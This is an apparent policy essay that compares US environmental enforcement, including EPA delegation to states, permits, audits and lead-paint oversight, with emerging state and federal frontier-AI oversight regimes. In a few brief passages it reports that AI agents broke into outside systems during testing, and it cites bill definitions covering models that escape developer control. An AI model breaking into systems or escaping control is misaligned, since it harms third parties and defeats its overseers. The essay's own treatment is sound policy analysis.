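# Delegating AI Oversight to States and Third-Party Auditors: Lessons from Environmental Enforcement

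## How environmental enforcement is delegated in the United States

The federal government sets minimum standards for pollution, and state agencies do most of the work of applying them, an arrangement lawyers call cooperative federalism. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the national rules for programs covering air pollution, water pollution, drinking water and hazardous waste. A state can apply to EPA to run one of these programs. Once EPA approves, the state issues permits, inspects facilities and fines violators.

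Delegation means that a government passes permitting, inspection or enforcement to another body, the delegate, but keeps final responsibility. The terms authorization and primacy both refer to EPA's approval of a state program. As the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) explains in *State Enforcement of Federal Environmental Laws*, EPA shares its jurisdiction with the state and does not give it away.

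Most delegated enforcement falls under four statutes: the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs hazardous waste. The air, water and waste laws put EPA in charge at first and encourage states to take over (Organ 2000, *Environmental Federalism Part I*). A state may decline and leave the job to EPA. If it accepts, it may exceed the national standards but not weaken them, and it may not make up for a weaker requirement with a stricter one elsewhere. For example, a state that holds a public hearing on every water permit may not, in exchange, give less than the required notice of the hearing (Code of Federal Regulations 2011). A few programs, including vehicle emissions and pesticide registration, remain federal in every state.

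### Why Congress chose this in the 1970s

William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first head, had worked under the older system for the Indiana attorney general in the early 1960s. In EPA's oral history *William D. Ruckelshaus* (1993), he recalled driving around the state in a panel truck with a sanitary engineer, taking samples from streams full of dead fish. The cases were easy to prove, but whenever they pushed a big company hard, it threatened to move south, where governors wanted the jobs, and the Indiana governor's office would call to ask what they were doing. Many people feared that states would keep loosening their rules to attract industry, a pattern that *Competitive Federalism* (2019), an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, calls the "race to the bottom".

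Federal officials could do little about it. They could hold a public hearing to embarrass a polluter, which sometimes worked. The encyclopedia entry *Federalism and Environmental Law* recounts that Congress also tried funding, mostly grants for sewage plants, before it turned to national standards in the 1970s. Ruckelshaus later told the Center for Public Integrity that Congress wanted a system with no "pollution havens".

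Congress set national standards but gave enforcement back to the same states that had done it badly. Ruckelshaus argued that the states already had the people and the interest but lacked backing. He called the EPA the "gorilla in the closet" because it could take over if a state proved too weak, and its mere presence would make companies more willing to settle with the state. Congress also promised, in the opening section of the Clean Water Act, to protect the states' "primary responsibilities and rights" over pollution.

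The law professor Hannah Wiseman argues in *Delegation and Dysfunction* (2018) that Congress and federal agencies sometimes delegate to pass hard decisions and blame to someone else. Her example is waste from oil and gas drilling. In 1988, EPA left most regulation of this waste to the states, knowing that they had not fully used their authority and probably would not.

### One factory's permit

Suppose a metal-plating works near Cincinnati wants to discharge treated wastewater into the Ohio River. It needs a permit, the document that tells one facility what it may emit and how it must monitor and report. EPA approved Ohio's water-permit program in March 1974, so the application goes to the state's environmental agency. In Massachusetts, New Hampshire or New Mexico it would go to EPA, since EPA's *NPDES State Program Authority*, the official table of approvals, shows none for those three states.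 (NPDES, the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System, is the formal name of the water-permit program.)

Section 402 of the Clean Water Act requires Ohio to send EPA a copy of the application and to notify the public and any state whose water the discharge might affect, which here could mean Kentucky and Indiana. If Indiana recommends a tighter limit and Ohio refuses, Ohio must give its reasons in writing. Ohio then sends EPA the permit it proposes to issue, and EPA has ninety days to object. If it objects, it must give its reasons and the limits it would have set. If Ohio still does not revise the permit, EPA may issue its own. EPA may also waive this review for whole classes of discharger, so a federal official does not necessarily read every permit.

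The permit lasts at most five years, and anyone may ask to see it. While the factory complies with it, the law treats the factory as meeting the Act's main limits on discharges, except for some toxic pollutants. The state official who writes the permit therefore decides what the federal standard requires of that factory. This gives states considerable power beyond conducting inspections and imposing fines.

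The factory then does much of the checking itself. It must monitor its own wastewater and report the results. State inspectors must have the power to enter the site, take their own measurements and demand records. Anyone who knowingly files a false report or tampers with a monitoring device risks a criminal fine.

When a factory breaks its permit, the state has the primary responsibility for punishing it. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Requirements for enforcement authority*, a state must be able to seek a court order against the discharge and to fine the firm at least $5,000 a day for each violation. The state's burden of proof cannot be higher than EPA's, so if EPA can fine a firm without proving that it knew about the violation, the state must be able to do the same. The law firm Crowell & Moring puts EPA's own maximum fine under the Clean Water Act in 2025 at $68,445 a day for each violation,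 nearly fourteen times what a state must be able to charge.

Ohio also has to report to EPA. An older legal handbook, *EPA enforcement*, describes quarterly reports in which states listed their major dischargers with significant violations and what they were doing about each one. A factory went on the list if, for instance, it exceeded its monthly limit for oxygen-depleting waste by more than 40 percent in two of the last six months. EPA has also reviewed state enforcement since 2004 through its *State Review Framework*. The National Law Review's *Much More Clean Water Act Enforcement Threatened, But EPA Role Remains Murky* (2021) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that year that many states were not giving EPA the information it needed to judge their water enforcement.

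EPA can still sue the factory directly, since nothing in section 402 limits its power to do so. Where it finds a state's penalty "substantially inadequate", it may bring a separate case, known as overfiling, though Wiseman notes that courts have narrowed that power. EPA's last resort against the state is to withdraw its authorization, after a public hearing and up to ninety days for the state to correct the problems.

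### How much of the work the states do

The United States delegates almost all environmental enforcement to the states. The table combines two documents from the Environmental Council of the States (ECOS), the association of state environmental agency heads. *National Environmental Protection* counts the states running each program as of March 2025, and *Permitting and Compliance Monitoring Activities for Major Programs* (2025) reports compliance checks for 2024 using EPA data.

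| Program | States running it | Facilities checked | State led | EPA led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 50 | 16,108 | 13,789 | 170 |
| Drinking water | 49 | 55,468 | 55,201 | 266 |
| Hazardous waste | 48 | 15,271 | 14,355 | 703 |
| Water discharges | 47 | 38,305 | 36,810 | 1,269 |

Local agencies led another 2,103 of the air checks, and most of the remainder were joint visits. Counting those joint visits, states took part in about 96 percent of the 125,152 checks and EPA in a little over 2 percent. State officials often claim to carry out more than 90 percent of the country's environmental law, as Shawn LaTourette, then New Jersey's environment commissioner, did on the panel published as *Cooperative Federalism and State Approaches to Environment and Energy* (Diamond, LaTourette and colleagues, 2026). For inspections, the states' share is higher than that figure. The counts do not measure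 how thorough the visits were or what happened after an inspector found a problem.

According to EPA's table of approvals, 27 states had taken over water permits by the end of 1975, three years after Congress passed the law. Texas did not do so until 1998, and Idaho until 2018. States are still taking over newer programs, and Wyoming recently became the fifth state EPA has approved to issue its own coal ash permits.

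### What the delegate knows and what it wants

In economists' terms, EPA is the principal, the party that needs work done, and Ohio is its agent, the party that does it. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and may want something different. A homeowner, for example, cannot see how many nails the roofer used, and the roofer may want to finish quickly. Similarly, Ohio's inspectors know the plating plant, while EPA mostly knows what Ohio reports about it, and Ohio's governor does not want the plant to move to Kentucky.

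The standard ways for a principal to protect itself are to watch the agent closely, tie the agent's pay to good work, or fire the agent. Wiseman finds each of these weak when the principal is the federal government and the agent is a state. EPA often lacks the staff to watch. Nobody has devised a way to make a state's pay depend on how clean its rivers are. Firing a state means withdrawing its authorization to run the program, which lawyers call the "nuclear" option. EPA would then have to run the program itself, with staff and money it may not have, against resistance from the state's politicians.

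A principal can also neglect its own part. In Flint, Michigan, lead contaminated the drinking water for months before the case drew national attention in early 2016. Congress had delegated regulation of drinking water to EPA, which had delegated it to Michigan, and the city ran the pipes and the treatment plant. Michigan's program was badly short of money, and EPA failed for months to make the city and the state obey the law. Wiseman concludes that someone has to check the federal agency as well as the states, both case by case and over the long run.

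State officials dislike being called agents of EPA. David Paylor, who ran Virginia's environmental agency for sixteen years, told the same 2025 panel that ECOS began calling the states "co-regulators" in 2006 or 2007, and that EPA said it did not know what they were talking about. ECOS (2026) urged EPA in an April resolution to honor its commitment to "generally defer to states" on inspections and enforcement. The term matters because a federal inspector who rechecks Ohio's work is doing ordinary management if Ohio is an agent, but is intruding and needs a reason if Ohio is a co-regulator with rights of its own. The Clean Water Act supports both readings, since it protects the states' primary role and leaves EPA's power to sue intact.

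Regulators can also delegate to private or partly private organizations. Under a 2005 energy law, a partly private organization drafts reliability standards for the electric grid, a federal commission approves or rejects them, and the two share enforcement. Proposals for new regimes more often use third-party auditors, private bodies that check compliance and are separate from both the regulator and the regulated firm. A state agency writes permits and levies fines, but it answers to a governor and legislature who also want jobs, which may influence its decisions. An auditor usually only reports what it finds, and it has a reason to find little if the firm it inspects chooses and pays it.

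Delegation tends to go wrong in three ways. The first is a resource gap, in which the delegate lacks the money or staff for the job. *Testimony of the Environmental Council of the States* (Wells, 2026) cites an estimate that federal grants once meant to cover 60 percent of the cost of carrying out the Clean Air Act now cover less than a quarter. The second is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or auditor serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. Its early signs can look mild, as the calls from the Indiana governor's office did. The third is uneven enforcement, in which the same violation brings a penalty in one state and nothing in the next. According to PEER, the state failings EPA listed in 2013 included routinely failing to identify serious violations and failing to impose proper penalties. The remedy for all three is the federal backstop, the powers EPA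 keeps to act when a delegate does not. EPA needs staff to use those powers, but its budget request for fiscal 2027 is 52 percent below the previous year's (EPA, 2026).

People who write AI law have understandable reasons for turning to this model. States have already passed statutes on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, while Congress is debating a federal minimum and how much state law it should displace. Cooperative federalism is an example of how to have both. The knowledge needed to test an AI system sits largely inside the companies and a few specialist groups, which makes private auditors attractive to a legislature that has no inspectorate of its own. A developer can also threaten to leave a strict state as easily as an Indiana manufacturer could. Pollution regulators seemed to start with one advantage, because Ruckelshaus arrived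 at EPA sure that the government knew which pollutants were dangerous, at what levels, and how to remove them at reasonable cost. About three months later he had begun to doubt all of this. AI regulators are starting with similar doubts, so whoever takes on their inspections will also have to work out what to look for.

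## Deciding which AI oversight tasks to delegate, and to whom

The United States has state laws on frontier AI but no delegated program like the one Ohio runs for water. No federal agency sets a minimum standard for frontier AI, approves states to apply it, or can take the work back. California, New York and Illinois wrote and enforce their own rules, roughly as Indiana did with pollution before 1970. Congress is considering several bills that would add federal oversight, and whoever designs it needs to know what the states already do.

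### Who enforces what in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, both laws require frontier developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, disclose their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. Neither state requires companies to hire an outside auditor, so the attorneys general mostly depend on whistleblowers and the press to learn when a company has misdescribed its safety work.

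Illinois tried to close that gap with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every three months, these developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

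The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and lists any material departures. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and must give the report to the agency and the attorney general. Since the law requires the company to follow its own plan, much of the auditor's work is comparing what the company promised with what it did. Cooley expects auditors will also have to make complex judgments about model safety, which a financial audit does not involve. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large.

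Two California measures of September 2026 concern the auditors themselves. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the name several laws and bills give to third-party auditors that a government licenses or designates. AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. Virginia's SB 384 also deals with independent verification. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is instead seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

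The White House has relied on voluntary pledges. On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, but these companies should have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

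In Congress, the main line of bills began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

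The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers must undergo a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an IVO to continuously assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Counting spending brings in heavily funded companies with few customers, which the Illinois revenue test would exempt from audits.

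On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, in the newsletter *Transformer*) compares the three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

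The table compares these. Cooley is the source for the auditor's role in the state laws, Trahan's office for the July bill, and Hashim and colleagues for the three later bills.

| Measure | Stage | Who enforces | Auditor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | State attorney general | None required |
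| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from January 2028 | State attorney general, with reports also going to the emergency agency | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July | House bill | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Yearly audit, plus continuous IVO assessment of the very largest |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Revised bill | New Commerce Department regulator | IVOs assess models |
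| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | New Commerce Department regulator | Government evaluators do the testing |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | New Commerce Department regulator, which licenses models | IVOs assess models |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Each company hires one by December 31, 2026 |

In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described the June draft as cooperative federalism in the manner of the Clean Air Act, with "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". The comparison is only partly apt. Under the Clean Air Act, a state runs the program and may set stricter limits. Under the June draft, a state attorney general could read the confidential reports and sue, but a federal center would write the standards and license the auditors, and for three years states could not add their own rules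 on model development. The office also named the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which is a closer match because state attorneys general sue to enforce a federal rule under that law too.

None of the federal bills, as their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, would let a state run the federal program as Ohio does. The federal government would delegate to private auditors, while states would either serve as extra enforcers or regulate independently under their own laws. Judging whether that division is sensible requires some test of which tasks suit which body.

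### Harm that crosses state lines

Before delegating a task to a state, the environmental record suggests asking whether the harm stays inside the state, how many parties the regulator must oversee, whether an inspector can measure compliance, and how much local knowledge helps.

The first consideration is where the harm falls, because that determines whether a state has reason to enforce a rule. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth *B* nationally, a share *s* of it in one state, and enforcement costs that state *c*. A state that counts only benefits to its own residents will enforce the rule when *sB* is greater than *c*, although the country gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*. Illinois has a little under 4 percent of the US population, so a rule that prevents $1 billion of evenly spread harm is worth less than $40 million to its residents. If enforcement cost Illinois $50 million, the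 state would have reason to refuse, even though the national benefit would be twenty times the cost.

The economist Hilary Sigman looked for this behavior in American rivers in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005). States took over water permits in different years, so she could compare the same stretch of river before and after a state upstream gained control. Her data came from monitoring stations around the country, from the 1970s into the 1990s. She gave each station its own baseline (a fixed effect) so that a river that had always been dirty did not count against the state upstream. Water quality was about 4 percent worse downstream of states that had taken over their permits, which she estimated cost people downstream $17 million a year.

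Those figures are evidence that delegation tempts states to pass pollution on to other states, but also that the effect was limited. Sigman measured water quality, not permits, so she had to infer free riding from where the damage appeared. States also chose when to apply for control, and a state might have applied just as its industry was changing for other reasons. Most importantly, every permit in her data had to meet the federal minimum, so the 4 percent figure doesn't show how states would behave without one.

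Frontier AI has no federal minimum standard yet, and its harms are less tied to geography than river pollution, which flows to known neighbors. According to Lau and colleagues, several companies disclosed in September that AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing. Those systems could have belonged to anyone with an internet connection. A state that inspects a developer well therefore gives most of the benefit to people who live elsewhere.

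The costs of regulation also cross state borders, which did not happen on the Ohio River. Kentucky can object to an Ohio permit, but it cannot write one for a factory in Cincinnati. Illinois can write rules for a developer in San Francisco, because its law applies based on computing power and revenue, not location. Most of the compliance cost then falls on a company, its employees and a tax base in another state. This can reverse the sum above, because a state with few developers may adopt a rule whose total cost exceeds its benefit when others pay most of that cost. Harm that crosses borders is an argument for a federal floor, while costs that cross borders are an argument for some limit on what each state can add. Sigman's evidence on rivers does not show how large the cost spillovers would be.

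### Whether states relax enforcement to compete

Economists and lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the race to the bottom that Congress feared exists. The law professor Richard Revesz, in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), argued that states compete for industry much as firms compete for customers, so a state that accepts somewhat dirtier air in return for jobs may be making a reasonable choice for its residents. He added that if federal law stops states from competing over pollution, they can compete in other ways, such as lower taxes or weaker workplace rules.

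That argument assumes that the people who get the jobs are also the people who breathe the air, and that a governor weighs residents' health as carefully as residents would. The calls from the Indiana governor's office to Ruckelshaus are a reason to doubt the second assumption.

*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), by the political scientist David Konisky, tested directly whether states race to the bottom. Konisky compared each state's yearly enforcement of the federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000 with enforcement in the states it competed with for investment, and found that the two moved together. In a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its rivals should ease off, while a state that is laxer should have no reason to tighten. Konisky did not find that pattern. States seemed to respond to one another's enforcement without all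 becoming laxer.

Like Sigman's, his test covers enforcement under a federal floor, so it can't show whether Congress was right about the 1960s. Counts of enforcement actions are also ambiguous. A state that brings fewer cases may have become lenient, or its factories may have started to comply. And two neighboring states can change their enforcement together because EPA pushed them both in the same year, not because either reacted to the other. Still, an AI bill that assumes states will inevitably undercut each other goes beyond the evidence from pollution, while Sigman's finding on spillovers better supports a federal minimum.

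The race may also work differently for AI. A manufacturer that left Indiana escaped its rules, but a developer that moves its offices from California to Texas still has to comply with Illinois law, and it gains little by moving if a law applies based on company size. The developer can still threaten to take high-paid jobs and tax revenue with it, and California has more of both to lose than any other state. That would make California the state most open to pressure, and its officials are also physically closest to several of the companies.

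### Few firms, no common unit

The main practical reason for delegating environmental work is its volume. EPA would have had to make about fifty times as many facility checks as it did in 2024 to lead them all itself. No federal agency was going to hire enough people for that, and the states already had inspectors near the plants.

Frontier AI has far less volume than this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, counts roughly five frontier labs and says that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessors, who would have to develop a new profession. The agency would still need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Trahan's office put its funding at $15 million a year,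 or about $3 million per lab if it did nothing else. The June draft would have authorized $100 million.

Vehicle emissions are a better environmental comparison here than a plating works. A few manufacturers sell the same engine in every state, so EPA certifies engines nationally instead of having fifty state agencies test each one. The Clean Air Act makes one exception, which lets California apply for a waiver to set stricter vehicle standards. Other states may then adopt California's standards but not write their own, so manufacturers face at most two sets of standards. Congress cancelled three of California's waivers in 2025 and the state sued, so the arrangement depends on continued political support. Still, it shows that a regulatory system can leave room for a stricter state without letting all fifty write their own engine standards.

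Measurement is a harder problem. Two inspectors with the same water samples will agree on whether a factory exceeded its limit, and by how much. No comparable test exists for whether an AI system is dangerously good at helping with a cyberattack, or likely to evade its developer's control. The 10²⁶ threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

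A state agency or auditor that cannot measure the safety of AI models directly will tend to check paperwork instead. This matters more when it reports to a higher authority, because it can show that every form arrived on time even if nobody knows whether the models are safe. Pollution regulators were also tempted to check paperwork, but they could test the water in a river.

AI also changes faster than the permit cycle. A water permit can last five years because a plating works changes little in that time. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He favors competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Trahan's office similarly argues that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. They may well be, but an agile auditor does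 not help much if it applies an outdated standard. The July FRONTIER Act gives its regulator 180 days to write the main rules and power to raise the size thresholds later. SAFE would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

Local knowledge was the states' strongest claim to a role in pollution control. State engineers knew which creek ran orange after a night shift and which plant managers returned calls. States have no similar advantage in overseeing frontier AI models.

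Other parts of the comparison still hold. Like factories, AI developers know more than their inspectors, report on themselves and can pressure a governor who wants the jobs they provide. The environmental record is therefore a good guide to how delegates behave, including how they fall short when nobody checks them, but a weaker guide to whether oversight of frontier models should be delegated to states at all.

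### A hiring tool used by local employers

Suppose several hundred warehouses, clinics and restaurants around Dayton use software that ranks job applicants. Rejected applicants live near the employers, so nearly all the harm stays in Ohio. There are too many employers for a federal agency to visit, and they often open, close and change software.

An inspector can also measure whether hiring software passes some groups of applicants less often than others. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer compares the rates at which a selection method passes each group. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.70, below the guideline of four-fifths (0.80). The ratio is not proof of discrimination, and it is unstable in small samples, because with ten applicants in a group a single decision moves the rate by ten points. But it lets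 a state inspector and an employer discuss the same number. New York City already requires a yearly independent bias audit of such tools that reports a similar ratio.

Local knowledge also helps. A state official can find out that a clinic mostly hires through two community colleges, or that the applicants one tool rejects have trouble with its English-language test. The job suits a state agency or a city on all four counts, with private auditors calculating the ratios.

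A vendor probably sells the same software to employers in forty states, so a defect in the underlying model would turn up in all of them. If forty agencies each tested the product, they would duplicate work, and thirty-nine would rely on records held elsewhere. It makes more sense for one national body to test the product and for each state to check how employers use it, much as a national engine certificate works alongside local air enforcement. The federal proposals already allow for this. The July FRONTIER Act preserves state rules on how people deploy and use AI, and the June draft preserved civil rights and workplace laws.

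### A frontier developer's plan for catastrophic risk

The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, certain serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Such harm would not be confined to one state. Only about five companies matter for overseeing these risks, and a state agency's knowledge of local conditions adds almost nothing to that work.

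Auditors have no reliable way to measure what matters most. Under the July bill, an IVO would judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as enough mitigation that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree about the size of the same model's risk by a factor of a hundred, and about its benefits as well, and no auditor's handbook resolves such disagreements.

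It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that states have no part. "Overseeing the plan" covers several jobs of very different difficulty, and a designer can assign them separately:

| Task | How to check it | Body best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish its plan and report incidents on time? | Compare dates with deadlines | State attorney general |
| Did it follow the plan? | Read internal records and interview staff | Third-party auditor, reporting to state and federal officials |
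| Is the plan good enough? | Test the models and weigh expert disagreement | Federal evaluators |
| Should this model stop running? | Act on the tests | Federal government |

A state lawyer needs no expertise in machine learning to see that a company took nine days to file an incident report when the law allowed three. In the second row, an auditor can tell whether the company ran the tests it promised, but only with access to unredacted records. The July bill gives IVOs that access.

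Congress is split over the third row. SAFE gives the testing to government evaluators, while MONITOR and FRONTIER give it to IVOs. Pollution control uses private auditors mainly because there are so many sites, a reason that doesn't apply to five labs. The remaining concern is that the government may not be able to hire people who understand the models, which the June draft tried to address by letting CAISI pay above the normal federal scale. If Congress provides the money, government testing looks like the better choice, since a federal evaluator does not need the lab as a client. If Congress creates the duty but leaves CAISI at $15 million, licensed auditors are probably better, because the government tests would not get done.

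### State experiment or one national rule

The usual argument for leaving room to the states is that they try things first, and they have done so with AI. California and New York required plans and incident reports, and then Illinois added audits. Trahan's office said the June draft would "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards, and it named all three states' statutes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around their shared elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, sees signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

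States have also acted while Congress has not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that little of the AI legislation in Congress has come close to enactment. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits begin. Federal policy can also change quickly. Lau and colleagues report that Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September and signed the safety accord later that month. As Trahan's office put it, having several enforcers means the federal government is not a single point of failure.

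However, states can learn less from these laws than the word "experiment" suggests. Sigman could learn from rivers because some states controlled their permits while others did not, and each had its own water. Five developers sell the same models everywhere and will be subject to the California, New York and Illinois laws at the same time. If their safety improves after 2028, nobody will be able to tell which state's law caused it, because no comparable group of companies will have avoided the Illinois audit. States can still learn useful things about procedure, including whether auditors find problems, whether the public learns anything from redacted reports, and how often a 72-hour deadline produces a useful report. They will not learn which rule prevents catastrophes, which would be much more valuable.

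One argument for a single national rule is that the states would be regulating the same five companies. A developer can have to report the same critical incident to one office in California within 15 days and another in Illinois within 72 hours. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so three states competing to hire them would each end up with too few. A single state can also make decisions for the whole country. If Florida succeeds against OpenAI, it will have stopped model development for the other forty-nine states, whose voters had no say. Obernolte's office presented FRONTIER as a national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and the July version accordingly barred states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden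 state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By December the politics had shifted, and none of the three leading bills would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. The Clean Water Act likewise sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, and most of the evidence in this area favors that arrangement. Spillovers justify the minimum, and nothing in Konisky's results suggests that stricter states do harm. The serious objection is that a state can impose costs on companies elsewhere. A single reporting form and deadline would remove much of the duplication while still letting states ask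 for more. If state laws begin to conflict, the model used for vehicles, with one federal rule and one stricter alternative, is available.

States will have work to do before any federal regulator begins operating. Starting in 2028, some of the country's most technically advanced companies will send audit reports to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will need staff who can understand them.

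## Testing and funding a state agency's capacity

Before the first audit reports arrive in 2028, nobody outside Illinois has to confirm that the state's emergency agency can understand them. Under environmental law, by contrast, a state must show that it has the laws, staff and money to run a program before EPA lets it do so. This check catches states that are unprepared at the start, but most resource gaps open later, when a grant loses value to inflation, fee income shrinks, experienced inspectors leave for better pay, or new plants open faster than the agency can hire.

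### What a state must show before it takes over

A state that wants to issue water permits sends EPA a package of documents. The governor asks for the program in writing, and the attorney general certifies that state law gives the agency the powers it needs. The agency describes how many people will work on the program, what they will do, what the program will cost over the first two years, and where the money will come from. The state also signs a memorandum of agreement with EPA's regional office. The memorandum specifies which permits EPA will review, how often the state will report, and how the two will coordinate inspections and enforcement.

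The two-year forecast is a weak point. Idaho won approval in 2018, so it had to forecast only to 2020, but its program has no end date.

The rules for lead paint go into more detail about what counts as capacity. State lead paint programs cover contractors who inspect, remove or disturb old paint in homes and daycare centers built before 1978. EPA has authorized 39 states to run the inspection and removal part, but only 15 to run the renovation part. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of Authorized State Lead-Based Paint Programs* (2025), a report by EPA's independent internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, lists the requirements for authorization. A state program must be "at least as protective" as the federal one, so the state needs rules for training courses, for certifying workers and firms, and for doing the work safely. The state must also have "appropriate infrastructure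 and government capacity". To show adequate enforcement, it needs legal authority, trained inspectors, a plan stating what resources it will commit, and regular reports to EPA.

Almost all the evidence of a state's capacity that EPA reviews before approving its program is on paper. A staffing plan shows what the state intends, but the legislature can freeze hiring the following spring. The review is still useful because EPA has the most leverage before approval. A state that wants the program will find money for six inspectors to get it, and EPA's only comparable threat afterwards is to take the whole program back.

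### Lead paint after approval

In February 2024, someone complained anonymously to the inspector general's hotline that one authorized state lacked the capacity to run its lead-paint programs. The investigators asked why EPA would not have known about such a problem, but did not try to determine whether the complaint was true. They read EPA's policies and interviewed staff at two headquarters offices and some of the ten regional offices.

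Federal rules require EPA to "periodically evaluate" each authorized lead program. In July 2025, the EPA Office of Inspector General reported that EPA was not meeting this requirement and had never defined "periodic". When investigators asked about evaluations, regional staff cited the reports that states file to keep their grants. The investigators compared those reports with nine required elements of a state program and found that they were enough to verify only the reporting requirement.

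States must also tell EPA about any "significant change" in their programs, but none of the staff the investigators interviewed knew of a policy defining the term. A state that moved its lead program into a smaller office could reasonably think it had nothing to report. Each of the two headquarters offices said that writing the missing guidance was not its job.

EPA has never withdrawn a state's lead-paint authorization, but it did not collect the information that would show whether any state had done poorly. The withdrawal process starts only after EPA concludes that something is wrong, and EPA had no policy on what evidence would justify that conclusion. Once the process starts, a state has 60 days to answer a notice and 180 days to agree on corrections, after which EPA must take the program back.

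The case shows how a careful initial test can give way to paperwork, even when a rule requires follow-up. The investigators did not inspect any state's work, so their findings do not show that a state program was failing or that a child was harmed as a result. Lead paint is also a small program, with about $15 million in federal grants in fiscal 2023, and EPA reviews state enforcement of the main air, water and waste laws more regularly. EPA accepted the recommendations and gave itself two years to write the guidance, so some programs that it authorized decades ago may get their first proper evaluation after 2027.

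### Grants and permit fees

Apart from state taxes, a state environmental agency has two main sources of money. One is federal grants. Each year the state writes a workplan, EPA's regional office pays, and the state reports on its progress. Congress can let these grants shrink without voting to weaken a program, because a grant that stays at the same dollar amount buys less every year. *State of Decline*, by Kelderman, Pelton and colleagues, reports that the grants that pay for states' core environmental staff have fallen by 30 percent since 2010 after inflation. The Trump administration has proposed cutting what is left by 91 percent.

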